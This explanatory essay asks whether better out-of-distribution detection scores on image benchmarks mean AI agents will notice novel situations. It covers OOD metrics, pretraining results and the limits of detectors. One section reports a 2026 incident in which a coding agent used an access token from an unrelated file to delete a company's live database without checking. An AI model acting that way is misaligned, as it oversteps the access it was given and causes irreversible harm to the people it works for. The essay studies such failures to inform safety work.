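# Do better out-of-distribution scores on image benchmarks show that AI agents will recognize novel situations?

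## The image test, the agent's task and the claim that links them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, or familiar, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The list makes testing convenient, because a picture of something not on it can serve as an unfamiliar input.

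Classifiers have become much better at detecting images unlike their training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the best score on one hard test from 85% to 96%, largely through pretraining, an initial round of broad training on a very large dataset. Meanwhile, companies have started to give work to AI agents, which take a sequence of actions in an environment and see the results. Agents also encounter situations unlike those in their training and testing, and carrying on regardless can do far more harm than mislabeling a photograph. So it is natural to hope that better image scores mean agents will recognize such situations. How reasonable that hope is depends first on what the image test measures.

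### How the image test works

The test starts with an ordinary image classifier. For example, researchers train a network on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). For any picture, the trained network outputs ten probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. It has no output for "something else", so the ten probabilities still add up to 1 when the picture shows an apple.

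The researchers then assemble two groups of test pictures. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a public test suite, the familiar group for CIFAR-10 consists of 9,000 photographs that show the ten classes the network learned but were not used to train it. The unfamiliar group comes from other collections, which contain objects from other classes, house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery. Pictures that overlap with the CIFAR classes must be removed from these collections, because a detector should not be penalized for accepting a picture of a dog when dogs are a familiar class. The suite leaves out 1,203 pictures from one collection for this reason. Some methods also train the detector on examples of unfamiliar pictures, a technique called outlier exposure, and the classes in those examples must then differ from the classes in the test. An earlier version of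 the suite broke this rule, which Zhang and colleagues admit made the problem trivial.

Every test picture now gets a novelty score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a standard set of tasks and measures for the problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used about the simplest score possible, taking the highest of the network's probabilities and treating a low value as a sign of novelty. The probability is a poor guide at face value. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave its top choice of digit an average probability of 91%. But a detector can work using only the order of the scores, and real digits usually scored even higher than noise. When a digit and a patch of noise were picked at random, the digit got the higher probability about 90% of the time.

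To turn scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold λ. The detector flags an input x as unfamiliar when its novelty score S(x) is at least λ and accepts it otherwise. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on the application, so researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

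Suppose a detector gives three familiar inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar inputs scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. No threshold classifies all six inputs correctly. A threshold of 0.25 catches every unfamiliar input but wrongly flags the familiar one at 0.4, while a threshold of 0.5 raises no false alarms but misses the unfamiliar one at 0.3.

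The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. With a thousand pictures in each group, an FPR95 of 20% means that the detector wrongly flags 50 familiar pictures and accepts 200 unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, as does the first version of the test suite, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (*OpenOOD*, 2022). The 2023 version treats unfamiliar pictures as the "positive" group, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as FPR95. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

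### What counts as unfamiliar in the test

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference distribution. A photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier but ordinary for a vehicle classifier. Zhang and colleagues remarked in 2023 that earlier papers, including the founding ones, had never formally defined the term. Under the definition they offered, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if the two hardly overlap. Formally, for any fraction δ below 1, some region of inputs and labels must hold more than δ of the new distribution's probability and essentially none of the reference distribution's.

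*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates differences between sources into two axes, semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a vision system with no category for bicycles is shown one. Covariate shift changes how things look but not their correct labels, as when the same system is used at night. In symbols, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

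The standard image test requires a detector to flag only semantic shift, meaning images of new classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that a model has no correct label for a new class, so it should make no prediction. A blurry dog is still a dog, and the ideal system recognizes it as one. This rule is sensible for a classifier, but it means that a detector can do its job without raising any alarm at nightfall. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* notes that performance may well get worse in the dark, and that a separate detector for this covariate shift would then be necessary.

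Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the familiar ones, are harder than far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. Fort and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include fish, flowers, trees and vehicles. For this classifier, pictures of house numbers are far-OOD, while pictures from CIFAR-10 are near-OOD because they show other animals and vehicles. The rise in score from 85% to 96% was for CIFAR-100 paired with CIFAR-10.

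The boundary between near and far depends on the version of the benchmark. In the 2022 suite, Yang and colleagues called a collection near if it differed from the familiar pictures only in its classes, and far if it also had an obviously different style. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the 2023 version sorted collections by how well existing detectors did on them, because with so many classes nobody could say clearly what content was close. A "near-OOD" label on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how hard a collection was for the detectors of 2023. Two collections, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, moved from the near group to the far group between the versions.

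### What an agent would have to notice

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), it had been working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them. When it hit a problem with its login credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a block of cloud storage. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, but the storage belonged to the live system. The deletion took nine seconds, and some of the rental firms' customers arrived to collect cars for which the firms could find no record.

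The command itself was ordinary. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, explains that the request carried valid credentials and that the company's interface handled it exactly as it would a request from a routine deployment script. The context made the command dangerous, because the token gave access to everything in the account and a business depended on the storage it targeted. When the founder of PocketOS later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Jacobs quotes the reply in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

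Text of this kind is weak evidence about what happened inside the model at the time. It is also hard to say whether the episode was strictly out-of-distribution, because that depends on what the model's training contained, and many human programmers have confused a test system with a live one. Still, the case gives a concrete example of the agent's task. Before the delete command, the agent needed to notice that its surroundings might not match its plan's assumptions, and then do something different, such as reading the documentation or asking the person in charge.

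PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate disaster backups. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions through that interface, which previously took effect at once and could not be undone. Other mistakes cannot be reversed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that some region is short of electricity. No operator would let an agent learn about overloads by repeatedly causing them on the real grid. Developers can rehearse in a simulator, but it differs from the grid in ways that its makers may not know about, so the first real overload is also the first chance to learn whether the agent notices anything unusual.

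Eliezer Yudkowsky made a far more extreme version of this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that developers cannot train a powerful system by letting it do catastrophic things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it where its failures are survivable and hope that the good behavior carries over to conditions where they are not. Those conditions are bound to differ from the training, because a system that can do great damage has options that the weaker system in the laboratory lacked. Yudkowsky concludes that people must get the problem right on the "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks what that phrase means and whether there has to be such a moment. The case for wanting agents to notice unfamiliar situations doesn't depend on the answer. It requires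 only that some actions can't be undone and some conditions can't be fully rehearsed, and an agent using a delete command with no undo already comes close to meeting both requirements.

Even if it worked, detection would be only a partial remedy. Yudkowsky's worry is whether good behavior survives the change of conditions, and a system might detect the change and still behave badly. But an agent that detects the change at least has an opportunity to stop. Amodei and colleagues suggest that it could then ask a human, fall back on a conservative plan, gather more information, or try the risky step first on a small scale where little can go wrong. They also note that there may be no time to ask in an emergency, and that in a complicated task it may be unclear what to ask.

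### How the two became connected

The connection between image tests and agents goes back to the same 2016 paper. Its running example is a cleaning robot that moves from a factory to an office, where it uses harsh cleaning materials that were fine on a factory floor, or tries to wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one before. The paper argues that a system trained on one distribution and used in another should often perform well, and should know when it is performing badly. It describes the second ability as a rare human skill, recognizing "our own ignorance", and moves freely between examples from classifiers (a confident wrong diagnosis) and from agents (the robot, the grid).

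Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited that paper to explain why their tests mattered, and Fort and colleagues cited it in 2021 when discussing the safe deployment of models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests agents in small artificial worlds. In one, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and then faces a map on which the bridge has moved by one square. Safety is still a motivation in papers from 2025. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* pairs specific causes of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and what comes later, with specific safety problems. Hodge, Paterson and Habli write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a safety guarantee for a robot or self-driving car covers only the operating conditions its engineers specified, and that OOD detection is meant to tell when the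 system has left them.

A problem's importance for safety is a good reason to work on it, but it doesn't establish that a better score on the image test is evidence about an agent in PocketOS's staging environment. Fort and colleagues measured classifiers, as did Hendrycks and Gimpel, so a reader who wants a conclusion about agents has to make that inference themselves.

### The inference in six premises

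Written out in full, the step from pictures to agents needs at least these premises:

1. A higher score shows sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs in general. The test uses a handful of picture collections, and the inference takes them to stand for everything else that a system might meet.
2. "Unfamiliar" means the same kind of thing for an agent. In the test, a picture is unfamiliar if its class is missing from the classifier's list. The PocketOS agent had no such list.
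3. Situations arrive independently of what the system does. In the test, the researchers fix the pictures in advance, and the classifier's output for one picture has no effect on the next.
4. Nobody chooses the situations to be missed. In the basic test, no opponent studies the detector and adjusts the pictures until they pass as familiar.
5. A system that registers novelty acts on it. The image test is over once the score exists, because the researchers do the rest. An agent has to turn the signal into a pause, a question or a change of plan.
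6. Ability shown in tests is present when the situation is real. This could fail if the real situation differs too much from the tests, or if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently when it isn't.

People who draw this inference may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that the gains on image tests should make us at least a little more confident that an advanced agent will recognize a novel situation. The strong claim is that the gains are enough evidence to rely on the agent to do so. Someone who believed the strong claim could reasonably give an agent a key to the whole account and skip the 48-hour delay on deletions, trusting the agent to stop when something was off.

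The weak claim can be true while the other is far from true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents built from models with poor image scores notice one in ten dangerous new situations, and agents built from models with excellent scores notice three in ten. The image score would then be informative, so the weak claim would be true, but even the better agents would miss seven in ten of the dangerous situations.

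The strong claim also depends more heavily on the premises than the weak claim does. It needs every premise to hold nearly always in the situations where a mistake would be permanent. The weak claim can survive a premise that holds only some of the time, although if a premise failed completely, the image scores might provide no evidence about agents. Even if a premise is false, agents may still recognize novel situations for reasons unrelated to image classifiers, but the evidence for that would have to come from observing agents.

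## How large-scale pretraining raised scores on hard image tests

Whether the image gains are evidence about agents depends partly on where they came from. They came from the network underneath the detector, which had learned from millions of other pictures before its training on the familiar classes began. The detectors themselves hardly changed, and the scoring rules that Fort and colleagues used in 2021 dated from 2016 and 2018. If researchers had instead tuned a detector to one particular pair of picture collections, its score would be weak evidence about anything else.

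### Two ways to compute a novelty score

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability, the simple score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the largest p_c. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give a maximum of about 91%. Logits of 14, 11 and 11 give the same result, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an input that fits every class badly can still get a high maximum probability if it fits one class slightly better than the others.

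The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's embedding of a picture, a list of numbers computed just before the final layer. Researchers run the training pictures through the network and average the embeddings of each class to get a class mean μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which describes how far embeddings typically spread around their class mean in each direction. The novelty score of a picture with embedding f(x) is its distance to the nearest class:

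M(x) = min over c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar pictures vary little. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and there are two classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0). The shared variance is 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, with no correlation. For a point at (0, 2), the distance to the class at (0, 0) is ½ (0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = 8 and the distance to the other is ½ (4²/4 + 2²/0.25) = 10, so its score is 8. For a point at (−4, 0), the two distances are ½ (4²/4) = 2 and ½ (8²/4) = 8, so its score is 2.

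In ordinary distance, (0, 2) is two units from the nearest mean and (−4, 0) is four units away. But (0, 2) is more unusual, because familiar embeddings are almost never two units above their mean, which is four standard deviations, though they are sometimes four units to the side, which is two standard deviations.

Neither rule can reliably detect novel images if the network's embeddings of them overlap with those of familiar classes. Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings of images from two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, and from one class outside CIFAR-100, automobiles. In a small network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped, and the automobiles got low novelty scores. In a pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the automobiles were far from both other groups.

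### The 2021 result

The best network in the study was a vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. It had first learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 classes. Fort and colleagues then continued its training on CIFAR-100, a step called fine-tuning, and tested it with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar group. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 96.2%, against a previous record of about 85%. With this network, even the maximum softmax probability, the oldest score in the field, beat that record, reaching 92.1%. When the two collections were swapped, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 98.5%.

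An AUROC of 96% still allows many errors. At the threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector also wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. Some of its apparent mistakes were due to faults in the data. CIFAR-10 contains a fox labeled as a cat and a kangaroo labeled as a deer, and many of its "automobiles" are vans of a kind that are labeled "bus" in CIFAR-100.

The authors also tried the task themselves, sorting 3,780 pictures over three sessions by clicking on those that belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes. They present their AUROC of 95.9% as a rough estimate, not as the best a person could do. It is not quite comparable with the detector's similar score. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the percentages sorted correctly in each group, so 95.9% means an average error of about 4%. At the threshold above, the detector missed 5% of one group and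 wrongly flagged 18.7% of the other, an average error of about 12%, so the human was probably still the better sorter.

Pretraining alone did not produce the 96%. Fort and colleagues compared several networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar group:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
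| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

A ResNet is an older design that processes an image by combining small local patterns. The smaller ResNet scored below the old record, even though it was pretrained on the same data as the transformers. The MLP-Mixer has no attention mechanism and scored almost as well as the transformers, so attention isn't essential to a high score.

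The last two rows isolate the effect of labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses pictures without their class names, and a network pretrained this way was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. For a fair comparison, the researchers took a transformer pretrained with labels and stopped its fine-tuning early, at about the same accuracy. It still scored 93.1%, against 88.8% for the self-supervised network.

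In *OODformer*, a separate team, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), reported almost the same score, 96.1%, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, pretraining raised a ResNet-50's score only from 87.5% to 89.9%, while a pretrained vision transformer reached 98.6%. They conclude that transformers suit the task better, but they pretrained every transformer they tested, so their comparison can't show how well the design would do without pretraining. The safest reading is that the large gains came from combining transformers with pretraining.

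### Gains from hints about the unfamiliar classes

Some of the highest scores from 2021 relied on outlier exposure. Fort and colleagues took one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a small classifier on the network's embeddings to recognize those classes as well as the hundred familiar ones from CIFAR-100. They used the total probability it gave to the ten extra classes as the novelty score. Ten pictures raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and a hundred raised it to 99.5%. With a pretrained network that had not been further trained on CIFAR-100, the same ten pictures gave only 88.7%.

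Class names can partly replace example pictures. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. When Fort and colleagues gave it only the names of the hundred familiar classes, its AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the names of the ten unfamiliar classes raised that to 94.7% (94.8% in the paper's abstract), although CLIP had no training on either collection for this purpose. Adding "the opposite of" each familiar class name instead gave 61.4%, worse than adding no names.

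This is useful when an operator knows what is likely to turn up. A food company, for example, can photograph the stones and bits of glass its sorting machine should reject. The method is much less relevant to an agent in a situation nobody foresaw, because the operator would have had no examples to give the detector. The 96% is therefore a better guide than the 98.7% to whether agents will recognize novel situations.

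### Image scores in 2025 and 2026

When the unfamiliar pictures differ plainly from the familiar ones, scores have almost no room to improve. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used collections of birds, cars, food and pets as the familiar classes, and pictures of wildlife, scenery, places and textures as the unfamiliar ones. Its method prompts a model that handles both text and images to suggest unfamiliar classes that might appear, then gives those names to CLIP. The average AUROC was 99.6%. A much simpler rule, which uses only how well a picture matches its closest familiar class name, got 99.5%.

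Results on the harder tests vary widely. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on a strong pretrained classifier of ImageNet's thousand classes and reported the best detector for each of 15 unfamiliar collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the best detector for each collection accepted 1.2% of the pictures in a collection of plants, 16.9% in NINCO, whose makers checked every picture for familiar objects, and 48.2% in the hardest of the older collections. These rates understate the errors to expect in use, because a user has to choose a detector before seeing the pictures it will receive.

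The hardest of the 15 is the new collection that gives the paper its name. Rozumnyi and colleagues built it from ImageNet pictures that are labeled as one of the dataset's thousand classes but show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled as an electric ray. Annotators examined 2,597 doubtful pictures and kept 655. The test is severe by design, because every picture in it had already got past the people who checked ImageNet's labels. The pictures also come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector gets little help from differences in photographic style. The best conventional detector accepted 64.4% of them.

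Names helped here too. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model guess close relatives of each familiar class, such as similar species or instruments, and added general dictionary words. The best image-and-text model accepted 51.2% of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar when given these names, and 6.0% when given the true names of what the pictures showed. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current features are good enough to solve their test and that only the list of names is missing. So the features already contained the information needed to tell the barb from a ray, but the detector could hardly use it without the name "Denison barb".

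CLIP-based detectors can still fail on specialized pictures. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million small objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. In one of their tasks, the familiar pictures show seven kinds of almond product. Two CLIP-based detectors that used no training pictures did worse than guessing. The better one had an AUROC of 43.7% when the unfamiliar objects were other foods and 37.5% when they were objects such as glass and stones, so the almonds usually got the higher novelty scores. CLIP named the right almond class only 34.7% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted the class descriptions it was given, while a small ResNet trained on the almonds was right 95.5% of the time. Krumpl and colleagues point out that close-up pictures from sorting machines are rare on the web, where CLIP's training data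 came from.

Ordinary detectors did better on the almonds, but not well enough to run the machine. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real almond products, the best detector overall, running on the small ResNet, also accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts. Food companies can rarely afford to discard 5% of good almonds, so Krumpl and colleagues also report results at a threshold that accepts 99%, where the error rates are even higher.

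### Better features or earlier exposure

Pretraining might raise these scores by giving a network better general features, which separate many kinds of things, including kinds absent from its training data. It might also raise them because the pretraining data already included the supposedly new classes. Such earlier exposure would help an agent only with situations that resemble something in that data, whereas better general features would also help with unprecedented ones.

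The CIFAR result can be read the second way. CIFAR-10 consists of common animals and vehicles, which are also plentiful in ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) used classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes to label CIFAR-10 pictures without any further training, after only matching the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet ones by hand. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) lists dozens of ImageNet classes that it excluded from pretraining because they were related to CIFAR-10, including many dog breeds and bird species. ImageNet-21k is larger still, so when Fort and colleagues' network received a picture of a truck as an "unfamiliar" input, it had almost certainly trained on trucks before.

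Fort and colleagues come close to making this point. They explain that people can do the sorting task without studying examples because they already know the ten classes, and add that large pretrained transformers gain a similar familiarity from the breadth of their training. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term PT-OOD for such pictures, which fall outside the task's classes (here, CIFAR-100's) but resemble the pretraining data.

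*In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, splits an unfamiliar image collection by whether its classes appear in ImageNet-21k, which helps show how much exposure matters. Most combinations of network and detector did better on the classes that appear there, as the exposure explanation predicts, although the two groups may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. But the same combination, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, did best on both groups. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21k made the best detectors even for classes that ImageNet-21k lacks.

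Krumpl and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one network design on the almond task both with and without ImageNet pretraining. When the unfamiliar objects were other foods, pretraining raised the AUROC of all six detectors they tried. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability, for example, rose from 73.1% to 87.7%. ImageNet has some food classes but no sorting-machine pictures of hundreds of grains, seeds and nuts, so having seen such images in pretraining is an unlikely explanation for gains this consistent. The gains varied widely, though. The detector that was best without pretraining rose only from 91.4% to 93.6%, and at the usual 95% threshold it accepted slightly more of the unfamiliar foods than before.

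The same paper warns about inflated scores in another part of its benchmark, where the unfamiliar pictures come from ImageNet and similar collections. A network pretrained on ImageNet has an advantage there that is unrelated to recognizing novelty. The paper recommends either training from scratch or excluding the test classes from the pretraining data.

Fort and colleagues' experiment with DNA nearly meets that standard. The familiar inputs were short stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones came from classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabeled DNA that included neither the test sequences nor the test classes, and it reached an AUROC of 77.5%, up from 64.8% for an older system. The older system was a different type of network, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. The new system was also far from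 reliable, because when it was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar sequences, it wrongly flagged 68% of the familiar ones.

More recent work on images also favors general features. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, to score each picture by its distance to the nearest familiar pictures. Without fine-tuning, this matched a more elaborate CLIP-based method on four standard ImageNet tests. Its average FPR95 was 29.3%, against 54.2% for a model of the CLIP type. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet's thousand classes made the results worse on three of the four tests, so the useful features came from the broad pretraining. However, that pretraining may have included unlabeled pictures of many of the "unfamiliar" objects.

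Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining also helps with classes that the pretraining data lacked. It probably accounts for part of the CIFAR result, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much. Fort and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to remove every class resembling CIFAR-10 from ImageNet-21k, pretrain the transformer again and repeat the measurement.

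### How closely detection follows general ability

A simpler explanation for the gains is that better networks are better at most tasks, including detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a classifier's ability to recognize that a picture shows none of the classes it knows correlates strongly with its accuracy on those classes. This held across network designs and training objectives, and on tests as large as ImageNet. They then improved the classifier's ordinary accuracy and used a basic detection score, the largest logit before softmax, to match or beat specialized methods on several benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues found that when they gave a network fewer training pictures, its accuracy and detection declined together, with detection falling most sharply for unfamiliar objects that resembled the familiar ones.

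The correlation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection is far from perfect. Fort and colleagues' larger ResNet was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than their plain vision transformer, yet its AUROC was five points lower. Koner and colleagues' ResNet-50 and very small transformer were both 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, but the transformer scored 94.4% at detecting CIFAR-100 images, while the ResNet scored 87.5%. So accuracy can't fully explain why transformers did so well.

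*Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed dozens of models and found that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. The title refers to the worry that developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper covers safety benchmarks broadly, but the work of Vaze and colleagues is more direct evidence for image detection and supports the same conclusion.

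If detection improves along with general ability, that is a reason to expect more capable agents to be better at recognizing unusual situations, which supports the weak claim. But it also makes the image scores less informative. Someone who already knows that a new model is much more capable than the last would expect it to do better on the image test, and would learn little from hearing that it did. The only new information would be the part of the score that general ability doesn't predict, such as the gap between ResNets and transformers of equal accuracy.

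### The case for expecting the gains to carry over

The best argument that the image gains carry over to agents starts with the similar way companies train agents. The language model inside an agent like Cursor is also a transformer that was pretrained very broadly and then trained further for particular kinds of work, on a far larger scale than the image models. Fort and colleagues' transformer learned to sort pictures into classes. Nobody trained it to detect novelty, but it also learned features that separate familiar from unfamiliar things well enough for a scoring rule from 2016 to use them. The DNA experiment suggests that this isn't limited to photographs. If pretraining on text and code has a similar effect, an agent's internal features may well differ between a routine deletion in a staging environment and one that reaches live data, even though no developer taught it that distinction.

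Earlier exposure weakens the CIFAR result as a test of true novelty, but on this view it is partly good news. Many of the situations that agents mishandle are new to the agent's task but familiar to people. Programmers have confused test systems with live ones for decades and written about it, so the model behind the PocketOS agent had probably trained on many such accounts. It was roughly like a CIFAR-100 classifier that receives a picture of a truck. Pretrained networks do best in this case, where something is missing from the current task but appeared in earlier training.

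The argument makes the weak claim plausible, but in every one of these experiments a researcher supplied the standard of comparison, whether class means, a collection of familiar pictures or a list of names, and read off the score. Features that distinguish a dangerous deletion from a routine one don't help an agent that doesn't use them. In the Denison barb test, for example, the best usable method still accepted about half of the pictures, even though the features could have been used to rule out nearly all of them.

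The other weakness is uneven coverage. Broad pretraining helps most where the pretraining data is rich, and CLIP's results on the almonds show how badly a broadly trained system can do where the data is thin. An agent working inside a company's private systems, with their own naming habits and undocumented connections between services, may face conditions more like the sorting machine's than the CIFAR test's. PocketOS's access token is an example. The general kind of mistake was well known, but the model could not have learned from any amount of pretraining data that this particular token gave access to the live database.

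## What a high score establishes for images and what it leaves open

Inferring from image benchmarks that agents will recognize novel situations assumes that a higher benchmark score shows sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs in general. That is a large claim even for images. It requires the novelty score to track novelty itself, not just something that happened to accompany novelty in a few image datasets.

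### What detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that users want the probability that a picture came from a different source than the training pictures, but the usual detectors measure something else. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. Scores based on logits, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how uncertain the classifier is about which familiar label to assign. Both distance and uncertainty often rise with the probability users want, which is why the detectors work at all, but nothing in a classifier's training guarantees this.

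Training encourages a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes. It does not encourage features that would separate those classes from everything else, because the training data contains nothing else. Li and colleagues trained a small network on only the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10, then gave it images of dogs. It labeled many of them as trucks, about as confidently as it labeled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated those dogs from the trucks.

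In another experiment, a ResNet trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy, but the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without using any features that distinguish cats from dogs. With dogs as the unfamiliar class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

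The networks in these toy cases have only two or three classes and learn an unusually narrow set of features, so Li and colleagues also measured how much information larger networks hold. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, the Oracle, to separate the features of familiar pictures from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on further pictures from both groups. A real detector never gets unfamiliar examples to train on, so the Oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any scoring rule could do with those features. They call the gap between that AUROC and 100% irreducible error. The term is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate the two groups better.

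The gap shrinks slowly as networks grow. The hardest comparison used ImageNet's thousand classes as the familiar pictures and ImageNet-OOD, a carefully cleaned collection of new classes, as the unfamiliar ones. On that comparison, the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error above 5%.

Practical detectors did worse than the Oracle, partly because most of the numbers in an embedding are irrelevant to any one kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. To estimate the effect of this noise, Li and colleagues compressed the features of four ImageNet networks into between 32 and 256 combinations, using both groups of pictures to choose them, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But combinations that suited ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at recognizing textures and wildlife, so a user would have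 to know what kind of novelty was coming to pick the right ones. The Denison barb test had the same difficulty, since its features were good enough but the name was missing.

Uncertainty is also a flawed measure of novelty, because a classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about novel ones. A photograph of a desk may include a keyboard and a mouse, and ImageNet has a class for each. A good classifier should be unsure which label to give, even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate such multi-label pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. The classifiers were as confident about a set of novel striped textures as about familiar objects, and every logit-based score performed at roughly chance level on them.

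Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures as familiar at the usual 95% threshold. The other logit-based scores also averaged more than 60%. But these averages hide progress. On ImageNet-OOD, a small ResNet accepted 83.2% of the pictures with the softmax score, while the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56.2% with the same score and 44.8% with the largest logit as the score.

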